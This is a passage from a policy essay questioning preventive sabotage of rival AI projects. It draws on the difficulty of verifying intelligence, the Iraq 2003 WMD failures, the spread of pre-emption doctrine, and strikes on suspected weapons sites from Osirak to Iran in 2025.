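An accurate forecast of a rival's AI capability would not show how the rival would use it. Evidence of planned misuse might include speeches, military plans or intercepted orders. Other governments can read a speech themselves, but they must rely on the service that intercepted an order to vouch for it, and they may suspect a forgery. In many cases there will be no plan to find because the rival's leaders will not have decided yet.

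Loss of control is a more technical matter, but it is no easier to demonstrate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* by comparing AI with nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and experts on both sides could agree on what the measurements showed. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent that can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Methods for studying what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive.

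An inspector with full access to a rival's system might therefore be unable to tell whether its makers could control it. The accusing state would have the same trouble proving that its own systems were safe.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government may have better evidence than any outsider and still be unwilling to show it, because publishing it would reveal how the government got it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that this often stops states from exposing another state's breach of international rules, even when they want to. An international organisation can help if it can receive secret material, act on it and keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting what they gave it, and that there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

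The dilemma is milder for evidence about hardware. Everyone knows satellites exist, so a government gives away little by publishing a satellite picture, especially if a commercial company could have taken it. Evidence about a lab's algorithms or unreleased models usually comes from an employee or from access to the lab's network. If only a few people know an internal result, publishing it could identify the source within hours.

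Some of the best evidence about a rival's AI would also be dangerous to release. A government that proved a rival's breakthrough by publishing the method would give the method to everyone, including states that had never been in the race. Even a government willing to lose its intelligence source would therefore have a good reason to keep this evidence secret.

An accused lab faces a similar choice. It could answer a false charge by opening its code and models to inspection, but that would reveal its secrets to competitors and perhaps to the state that accused it. Pachocki hesitated to publish even a few perplexity scores because they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Other governments should therefore be slow to treat a lab's refusal to allow inspection as a sign of guilt.

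Espionage makes the problem worse. Arnold points out that a spy who can report on a rival's progress can usually also steal the research, and the rival cannot tell which the spy was sent to do. The rival is likely to respond with more secrecy, and possibly with false information that makes its project look less advanced, so later evidence would be scarcer and less trustworthy.

### How doubt leads to attacks on harmless targets

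*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models how uncertainty of this kind can cause wars. One state chooses whether to invest in arms that would shift the balance of power, and its adversary chooses whether to attack first. If the adversary can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the first state knows that arming would bring an attack and so does not arm. If the adversary cannot see the investment, the first state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and its target may turn out not to have been arming. The paper illustrates the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

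They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the likelier states are to launch it against a target that is not arming. In a simplified version of the reasoning, let *p* be the chance that the target is arming, *L* the loss that an attack would avert if it is, and *W* the loss that the state would suffer by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *W*, or when *p* is greater than *W/L*. If *L* is twenty times *W*, the threshold is 5 per cent. Of the attacks launched at that level of suspicion, nineteen in twenty would hit a target that was not arming. Reducing *W* or making the attack more effective lowers the threshold further.

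The case for MAIM combines a very large *L* with the modest *W* of quiet sabotage, so by its advocates' own reckoning a state should act on thin evidence. They could reply that a mistake would also do little harm, because wrongly disabling a data centre is far less serious than destroying a city. That is a fair answer if the operation is mild and stays mild, but it is much less reassuring if the target is a nuclear power that regards the attack as an act of war.

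Judging by the model, MAIM would work best if rivals could see each other's projects clearly, because nobody would then start a threatening project or need to attack one. MAIM's proposers ask for transparency for much the same reason. But in the model a state knows whether it is arming, whereas an AI company may appear to be arming simply by improving its product. The company's government could not avoid suspicion without giving up much of the industry.

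Disagreement about who is ahead could make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may form different views of the balance of power and both expect to win a war. Arnold describes a related spiral, in which each side thinks the other may be about to attack its project and feels pressure to strike first. This can start even if neither side is building anything unusual.

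### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world has 100 advanced AI projects, of which 2 are dangerous. An intelligence service correctly flags 90 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, which would be an impressive record. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous projects and 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones, or 6.7 in all, so only about 27 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous.

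Now suppose that five states each judge the same projects independently and equally well. The probability that at least one of them flags a given harmless project is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, so about 22 of the 98 harmless projects would be flagged. If one state's example persuaded four others to adopt the same policy, the chance that a harmless project came under suspicion from a state prepared to act on it would therefore rise from 5 to 23 per cent, even if nobody lied and nobody's intelligence got worse. That increase is one way to measure the harm of a licence effect.

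| Inputs | Projects that one state flags | Share of these that are dangerous | Chance that at least one of five states flags a given harmless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 | 27% | 23% |
| The service flags every dangerous project | 6.9 | 29% | 23% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of harmless projects | 2.8 | 65% | 5% |
| It wrongly flags 20% of harmless projects | 21.4 | 8% | 67% |
| 10 projects are dangerous, not 2 | 13.5 | 67% | 23% |

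Detecting every dangerous project would barely improve the result, because most of the errors are false alarms about harmless projects, which are far more numerous. Reducing false alarms would help a great deal. The result would also improve if more of the projects were dangerous. Someone who thinks most frontier labs are dangerous will therefore think the example understates both the danger from labs and how often intelligence agencies are right when they accuse one.

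Under the rule *pL* > *W*, a 27 per cent chance justifies an attack if the loss it would avert is more than about 3.7 times the harm it would cause. An advocate of sabotage could therefore accept every number in the example and still recommend disabling all the flagged projects.

The assumption that the five states judge independently is unrealistic, because allied agencies exchange reports and may all rely on the same defector. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that a harmless project came under suspicion would stay at 5 per cent, but their agreement would confirm nothing. If their judgements were independent, requiring at least two of the five to agree would cut that chance to about 2 per cent and still catch nearly every dangerous project.

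Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. Dangerous projects have more reason to hide, so a service would probably catch fewer than 90 per cent of them. A service also looks hardest at the countries its government already fears, and may interpret what it finds there less charitably. It also judges each project repeatedly. If a harmless project had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there would be a 23 per cent chance that a single state would flag it at least once in five years.

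However, governments do not attack every project they suspect. Most would first ask for more evidence, protest or negotiate, so the figures show which projects would come under suspicion, not how many would be attacked.

No government could supply the real numbers. Danger is a matter of degree, and people who work on AI disagree about how many projects are dangerous. An intelligence service can normally estimate its error rate by finding out later which of its warnings were right. It cannot yet do this for warnings about superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

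## Iraq in 2003 and the states that cited it afterwards

Outsiders have rarely checked a government's secret claims about a rival as thoroughly as they checked American claims about Iraq. The United States described its evidence to the Security Council in February 2003, international inspectors tested parts of it over the next month, and after the invasion in March an American-led team searched the country. Debs and Monteiro used this war as the example for their model of mistaken preventive attacks.

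After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In November 2002 it adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors returned after a four-year absence. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, led the search for a nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American evidence to the Council. He said that he could not reveal everything but that every statement had solid sources behind it (White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003).

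### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the part that can fuel a bomb. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets.

American agencies disagreed before the war about what the tubes were for. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the WMD Commission that President Bush appointed to study the intelligence failure, records that the CIA thought the tubes' cost and precision far exceeded what a rocket needed. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who were the government's rocket experts, agreed that rockets were highly unlikely. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought that rockets were a more plausible use than centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau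 sided with it.

Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes, but that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges rather than rockets. He then argued for centrifuges himself, as "an old Army trooper". He said the tubes' specifications were stricter than those for comparable American rockets, and that he could not see why anyone would put a smooth protective coating on something that was about to blow up.

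The IAEA could test this claim without secret sources. ElBaradei's team visited factories, interviewed engineers, and collected design documents, purchase records and the minutes of committee meetings. At the Council meeting on 7 March (United Nations, 2003), he reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to manage the redesign needed for that use. Powell replied that the agency had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991, shortly before it discovered a large nuclear programme.

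The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq and reported in 2004, agreed with ElBaradei that the tubes were for rockets. By the WMD Commission's account, it found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because their rockets were inaccurate and an impatient superior had left them no time to find out why. The coating was probably a response to corrosion. Iraq also owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited a centrifuge better. The Group acknowledged that some evidence fitted the rocket explanation badly, since Iraq was accepting cruder domestically made tubes for the same rockets, and attributed this to bureaucracy and fear. The commission considered the tubes' purpose a technical question whose critical facts had been "known or knowable".

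A dispute about why a country is buying AI chips could look much like the dispute about why Iraq was buying aluminum tubes. The IAEA settled the question of the tubes in about three months only because Iraq was legally obliged to let inspectors into its factories.

### Curveball

Powell claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories on trucks and railway wagons. He cited four people, including an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one of these laboratories and had been there when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories, on perhaps 18 trucks, and asked how long inspectors would need to find even one of the trucks.

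American agencies called the engineer Curveball. He had told his story to a foreign intelligence service, which passed it to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let Americans question him, and said at various times that he refused to speak to them and that he knew no English. An American official who met him once, for a medical evaluation, thought his English was excellent and that he had a hangover. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence branch did not try to validate him. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the matter to analysts, who could judge whether the story was technically plausible but not whether he was honest.

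The analysts grew more confident as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2002, in the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the American intelligence agencies, they had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. They cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but nearly all the information came from Curveball. Two of the other three sources supplied one report each, and one of those two retracted his after the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared the third a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so it went into the estimate.

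Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thinks the laboratories are as likely as not to exist, and that each report is three times as likely if they do exist as if they don't. Four independent reports raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. One such report raises them to only 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the source is inventing his story and would have told it in either case, the odds do not change. Powell's audience had reason to think it was hearing four independent reports, but it was probably hearing an invented story.

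Some CIA officers doubted Curveball. In the autumn of 2002, the head of one of the agency's regional divisions asked a representative of the foreign intelligence service for access to him. The representative said that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this in public. The division head was not very concerned, because he assumed the agency had other sources. At a heated meeting in December, one of his subordinates argued against using the information, but an analyst who knew the reports far better argued for it and prevailed. The next day, the foreign service agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source.

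Nobody told Powell about any of this. The secrecy that protected Curveball from Iraq also kept the Secretary of State from checking the story he had to defend, so the problem went beyond critics' usual complaint that the public cannot check secret evidence.

The search for the laboratories was no better a test, because analysts interpreted every failure to find them as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly used, analysts suggested that it was temporary and meant to deceive them. A CIA memorandum cited years of fruitless UN searches as evidence that the units were "well hidden". On 7 March Blix reported no sign of mobile production so far. After the invasion American forces captured two trailers that the CIA took to be the laboratories, and Curveball recognised some of the parts in photographs. The Iraq Survey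 Group concluded that the trailers were for making hydrogen and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### The supposed nuclear revival

The nuclear claim was the broadest of the three and depended partly on the tubes. The October estimate stated with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Besides the tubes, it cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, a regrouping of nuclear scientists, and construction at suspect sites. Only the State Department's bureau dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion on the other evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, to which no other agency gave much weight. The conclusion alone did not show that the agencies had relied on different evidence, some of which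 other agencies rejected.

The African reports came from another foreign service and described a plan by Niger to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate. American agencies had the supporting documents from October 2002 but did not examine them properly for months. President Bush used the allegation in his January 2003 State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. Powell left it out of his speech. The United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February, and the agency found forged signatures, misspellings, wrong titles for officials, and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Four days after ElBaradei announced that the documents were not authentic, the CIA's classified paper *Iraq* (2003) said that its analysts did not dispute his conclusion.

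ElBaradei also reported that, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined since then.

The American analysts had reasons for their suspicions. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and its biological work until 1995, and Iraq had lied about both. In March 2003 Blix said that Iraq's cooperation had improved but had not been immediate, and that resolving the remaining questions would take months. He still did not say that Iraq was disarmed. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days after he spoke.

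Iraq had to prove a negative. UN News' *Refuting US charges in Security Council, Iraq reaffirms commitment to UN inspections* reports that Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, told the Council that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that nobody could confirm that Powell's recordings of intercepted conversations were genuine. In a letter two weeks later, Aldouri (2003) complained that he had been allowed seven minutes, while Powell had spoken for 90. He was right about the weapons, but his government's record gave other states little reason to believe him.

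The WMD Commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but found no indication that they had distorted the evidence, which suggests that their mistake was sincere. It did not have the authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence, and people still argue about whether the politicians were sincere.

### The doctrine and the legal case

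The Bush administration had announced a general policy on striking first in September 2002. Chapter V of its National Security Strategy, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, accepts that lawyers had usually required a visible danger, such as an army preparing to attack, before a state could strike first. It then proposes to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who could attack without warning using weapons that are easy to hide. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Administration officials called this pre-emption, but it included much of what lawyers call prevention.

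Kucia (2002) reported criticism from allies and members of Congress. According to Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, the formal doctrine was new, but the practice of preventive force and the arguments over it were older. The administration tried to limit the doctrine by promising better intelligence and common assessments with allies, and by warning other countries not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression". It did not explain who would decide which uses were pretexts.

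Many people assume that the United States invaded Iraq under this doctrine, but its formal legal case was different. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, reported the invasion to the Council. He made an argument in three steps:

1. Resolution 678 of 1990 had authorised force against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait.
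2. Resolution 687 of 1991 had set the terms of the ceasefire, including disarmament.
3. Iraq had broken those terms, as the Council confirmed in Resolution 1441, so the ceasefire no longer held and the authority to use force revived.

Only one sentence of the American letter mentions defending the United States from the threat posed by Iraq. Britain had declined to rely on the American doctrine, and made the same case from the same resolutions in its own letter to the United Nations (2003). Australia stated in the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Australia* (2003) that the aim was to make Iraq comply with its obligations to disarm. A former government lawyer who helped to draft such letters confirms in Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* that the United States did not rely on preventive self-defence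 in 2003.

The American argument that old Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion was weak. Other states had not accepted earlier American claims that such resolutions implied permission to attack Iraq, according to the British lawyer Christine Gray, whom Bordelon cites. The United States had also tried and failed to obtain a new resolution that explicitly authorised force, which suggests that the old ones were not enough. But by appealing to the Council's authority, the United States conceded that it needed authorisation, which helps to confirm the rule against force under the reasoning in paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment. Later states could make little use of the argument to justify disabling an AI project, because no resolution requires any country to give one up and so there is no old permission to revive.

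American officials made this record less clear, however. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that President Bush's speech of 17 March cited the resolutions but also claimed a "sovereign authority" to use force for national security. State Department lawyers later published a defence of the war that combined the resolutions with pre-emption. Few people outside foreign ministries read letters to the Security Council, and most of the world remembers a war that the United States justified by hidden weapons. Governments would find almost no legal authority in the Iraq case, but those looking for an example of how a great power behaves would remember the justification given on television.

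### Who took up the doctrine

Officials in several countries claimed a similar right within about three years of the strategy's publication, and the list included some of Washington's adversaries.

| State | What officials asserted | What the state did later |
|---|---|---|
| India | In September 2002 the minister Jaswant Singh said that every country had a right to pre-emption. | It called an air strike on a militant camp in Pakistan in 2019 pre-emptive. |
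| Australia | In December 2002 Prime Minister John Howard defended the idea of striking terrorists abroad before they could attack. | It joined the invasion of Iraq, citing the Council's resolutions. It did not strike a neighbour. |
| France | Its military programme for 2003 to 2008 left room for pre-emptive action. | It opposed the Iraq war. |
| Taiwan | In October 2003 the defence minister would not rule out pre-emptive attacks on mainland China. | It made no such attack. |
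| Russia | In 2003 its defence minister refused to give up the option of pre-emptive strikes. In 2004 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was preparing preventive strikes on terrorists. | It invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022, giving other legal reasons as well. |
| Iran | In August 2004 its defence minister suggested that preventive operations were not an American monopoly. | It made no preventive attack on the United States or Israel in the years that followed. |
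| North Korea | In September 2004 an official used the same argument about a monopoly. | It built nuclear weapons, which it called a defence against American pre-emption. |

The doctrine's language plainly spread. Singh spoke ten days after the White House published its strategy and almost six months before the invasion, so he was responding to the announcement, not the war. Some governments, such as France's, adopted part of the idea while condemning the invasion of Iraq. The statements from Tehran and Pyongyang are close to what opponents of preventive action predict, since both governments claimed for themselves a justification written with them in mind.

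There are far fewer examples of action than of such statements. Most of the statements concerned terrorists, and a raid on a militant camp is very different from an attack on another government's weapons programme. Some were probably empty threats meant to deter an attack. North Korea responded by arming itself, which is a harm caused by the American doctrine but not a licence effect, because a state that arms against an expected attack is not attacking anyone. Only Russia went on to launch a large invasion and compare it with Iraq.

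### Russia in 2022

In March 2003 Russia insisted that the Security Council keep control of any settlement in Iraq, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003) records. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine without asking the Council, then reported the invasion under Article 51. The report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), consisted of the text of Putin's speech from that morning.

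In his speech, Putin said that Russia was defending, at their request, two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine that it had just recognised as states. He also said that NATO's expansion threatened Russia's existence, that a clash with Ukraine's leaders was only a matter of time, and that they aspired to nuclear weapons. These last three claims are preventive reasoning, and the one about nuclear weapons is a capability claim. Chatham House's *Ukraine* (2022), a lawyer's analysis of the speech, finds that nobody had threatened Russia with force. Kis Kelemen's *Russian Aggression against Ukraine in 2022 under Jus ad Bellum* also concludes that none of Russia's possible justifications has a basis in existing law.

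In the same speech, Putin said that the United States had invaded Iraq without any legal grounds, and recalled Powell holding up a vial before the Council as proof of weapons that turned out not to exist. Because the letter enclosed the whole speech, this passage became part of Russia's official claim of self-defence. Putin used Iraq, along with the bombing of Yugoslavia and the intervention in Libya, to argue that Western governments had no standing to lecture him. He did not claim there the right that the United States had claimed, and he could hardly cite an invasion he called illegal as legal authority.

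In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia also alleged in the Security Council that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russian officials had for years made similar accusations about American-backed laboratories in neighbouring countries. The United States had funded many of the Ukrainian laboratories under a programme that began after the Cold War to secure dangerous material in the former Soviet Union. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 2 November the Council voted on a Russian proposal for a commission to investigate. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without a veto, because a resolution needs nine votes in favour.

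Russia's allegation resembles Powell's 2003 warning that ordinary industry could hide a weapons programme and switch between civilian and weapons production. Any state can make that argument about a rival's laboratories, because almost any laboratory that studies dangerous diseases could also be developing weapons. Iraq had resident inspectors in 2003 who could check such claims, but Ukraine had none, because the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate. The ten abstentions may show that a government can sustain an allegation with very little evidence if nobody has the job of checking it, but they do not show that those states believed Russia.

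In *The Russian Reversal*, Combe asks whether Russia was "taking a page from the U.S." It is hard to argue that the Iraq war caused Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had already sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014, and Putin's stated concerns were about Ukraine and NATO. Russia's allegation about biological laboratories in Ukraine predated the invasion, but Putin did not mention it in the speech announcing the attack.

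Iraq may have made Russia's invasion of Ukraine somewhat easier to defend in countries that resented American conduct. This effect is hard to separate from other motives, because some of the states that declined to condemn Russia bought its weapons or oil. According to the Lieber Institute's *Russia's "Special Military Operation" and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense*, eleven Security Council members voted to condemn the invasion, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution with the only vote against. In the General Assembly a few days later, 141 states voted to deplore the invasion and five voted against. Any political cover that Iraq gave Putin did not affect the result much. He seems to have cited Iraq mostly to justify a decision he had made for other reasons.

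### Did the rule weaken?

Of the four signs of norm erosion, frequency gives the weakest evidence. No series of invasions over suspected weapons followed Iraq, and Russia justified its attack on Ukraine mainly on other grounds. The reuse of justifications gives better but mixed evidence. The table shows that governments readily repeated the language of pre-emption, but almost none reused Negroponte's argument about revived resolutions.

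Opposition to the war began before the invasion and continued after it. After Powell spoke in February 2003, China, Russia and France asked for more inspections, RFE/RL reported. On 7 March the French foreign minister told the Council that France would not allow a resolution authorising the automatic use of force, and Germany, Syria and Mexico also argued for continuing peacefully. By then Arab foreign ministers had declared their opposition and millions of people had marched against the war. Annan warned about precedents that September, and the German and Spanish heads of government also spoke against the war or its reasoning.

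Most states that objected to the American war later tolerated it. The Security Council, where the United States and Britain hold vetoes, never condemned the invasion, and by October 2003 it had authorised a multinational force to keep order in the occupied country. The General Assembly passed nothing comparable to its 2022 resolution on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A third country comparing the two cases might conclude that the penalty for an unlawful invasion depends heavily on who commits it.

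The United States and Russia each sent the Security Council a legal explanation for using force, so neither acted as if the rule against it had gone. The strongest evidence that the rule has eroded is the White House's open attempt in 2002 to loosen the meaning of "imminent". A government that wanted to disable a rival's AI project could still quote that year's argument for acting even when the time and place of an attack are uncertain to justify doing so.

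The bad evidence used to justify the Iraq war has also made it harder for governments to justify force with secret claims. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus, which British intelligence attributed to the Syrian regime. Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. UN inspectors later confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used, but did not identify who used it.

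An accurate American warning met the same suspicion in 2022. On 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. He acknowledged that some people doubted the information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong, and said that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Several European governments remained sceptical, but Russia invaded within a week. A government with good evidence about a rival's AI project would face similar doubts, and successful sabotage would not resolve them.

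## Strikes on suspected weapons programmes, 1981 to 2026

Disabling a rival's computing centre would be more like an air raid on a single building than like the invasion of Iraq. Israel and the United States have carried out several such raids on sites where, they said, a hostile government was making or would soon make weapons of mass destruction. Five cases over 45 years show how other governments respond when the evidence is good, bad or secret. The list omits some other strikes, such as those Iran and Iraq made on each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war.

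| Case | Claim | Public evidence | Independent check | Legal justification | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 (Israel) | A new reactor would supply material for bombs. | The reactor was no secret, but Iraq's intentions were a matter of inference. | IAEA inspectors had found no breach. | Self-defence against a future nuclear threat | The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. |
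| Al-Shifa, Sudan, August 1998 (US) | A factory had links to nerve agent and to Osama bin Laden. | Officials described a soil sample but did not release it. | The UN made none. | Self-defence after two embassy bombings and against further attacks | Governments split, and the Council did nothing. |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 (Israel) | A building in the desert was a secret reactor. | None at the time. The US released photographs seven months later. | In 2011 the IAEA judged it very likely a reactor. | Israel gave none. | Almost nobody protested. |
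| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 (Israel, then US) | Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. | The IAEA published figures on enriched uranium. The attackers disclosed little. | The IAEA had found breaches but no proof of a weapons effort. | Israel pleaded a last chance to act and an existing conflict. The US pleaded collective self-defence. | Arab and Islamic organisations objected. The G7 backed Israel. |
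| War on Iran, from February 2026 (Israel and US) | Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme and adding missiles. | The attackers disclosed little. | The IAEA had lost much of its access. | A conflict with Iran had never ended. | Many Western governments were mild or supportive. |

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection by the IAEA. Israel argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later would spread radioactive material.

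The IAEA's head told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no breach. Israel replied that inspections could not be relied on to stop Iraq later. Both could have been right, because finding no breach so far did not show that inspections would prevent one later.

On 19 June the Council adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts, it also called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which Israel has not done. The United States voted in favour. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) quotes the American view that a state's capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". A government whose AI project had been attacked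 could cite that statement as strong support for its case.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, explained her vote to the Council on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A state could get round that objection by negotiating first and then striking. In both of its letters about Iran, in 2025 and 2026, the United States said it had exhausted peaceful measures.

The condemnation had few consequences for Israel. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Washington delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft for only a few months. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel would do the same again, and the policy is still called the Begin Doctrine.

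Later discoveries did not settle whether Israel had been right, and nobody can now find out what Iraq would have done with the reactor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, which seemed to vindicate suspicion of Saddam Hussein. But the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's interest in a bomb was unfocused before 1981, and that the raid itself persuaded Saddam to commit to a secret programme.

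### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles hit camps in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials linked the factory to bin Laden and to the nerve agent VX. Their main evidence was that soil an agent had collected near the factory contained, they said, EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

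American officials never released the soil sample or the laboratory results they used to justify the 1998 strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan. Some of them at first wrongly said that the factory made no commercial medicines. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators. The United States replied that its evidence was sufficient, and the Council sent nobody. The factory's owner hired experts who found no trace of EMPTA, the nerve-agent precursor the CIA said was in the sample, but they were working for him and took their samples after the attack. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment, although the senior officials involved still defended the decision.

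Britain and Germany supported the American strikes, while Russia criticised them and the Arab League condemned the one on Sudan. Terrorists had just killed more than 200 people, so friendly governments could endorse the strikes as a response to terrorism without examining the soil evidence.

Al-Shifa is probably the closest of the five cases to an attack on an AI project. The target was a commercial plant with an innocent use, the evidence was technical and secret, and no inspectorate was responsible for checking it. A licence effect is hard to find, and the weakness of the claim seems to have made the United States more cautious, at least for a while. The 9/11 Commission thought that criticism of the evidence was one of several things that probably made American leaders warier of using force against bin Laden in the following years.

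### Al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel would not confirm the raid. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace, denied that the building had anything to do with nuclear work, and quickly cleared the site. North Korea was almost the only other country to condemn the attack.

In April 2008 American officials released photographs and said that the building had been a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. They had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the plant Syria would have needed to extract plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, still head of the IAEA, complained that governments had withheld this information from his agency and that Israel's use of force undermined verification. His inspectors visited in June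 2008 and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

So Israel's claim was probably true. But the governments that kept quiet in September 2007 had seen none of the evidence, so their silence cannot have been a judgment of it. Syria had few allies and its own reasons to avoid questions about the site. Because Israel said nothing, other governments did not have to agree or disagree.

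Israel's 2007 raid on Syria is the best example for people who think that secrecy protects the rules on force. Israel kept the raid secret and claimed no new right, so there was nothing for other states to accept. But when Israel admitted the raid in March 2018, its intelligence minister presented it as a warning to Iran, promoting the policy behind the attack.

By 2007, Israel's raid on an inspected reactor, which it openly defended, had drawn the harshest reaction, and the raid on al-Kibar, a building that outsiders knew nothing about, had drawn the mildest. Governments were not responding to the quality of the evidence. The claim about al-Shifa drew public support from important governments, though there is little reason to believe it, while the claim about al-Kibar, which was probably true, drew silence.

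### Iran in June 2025

Outsiders knew far more about Iran's nuclear programme than they had about al-Shifa or al-Kibar. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Most power stations need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent. With further enrichment, the stock would have been enough for about ten bombs. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites.

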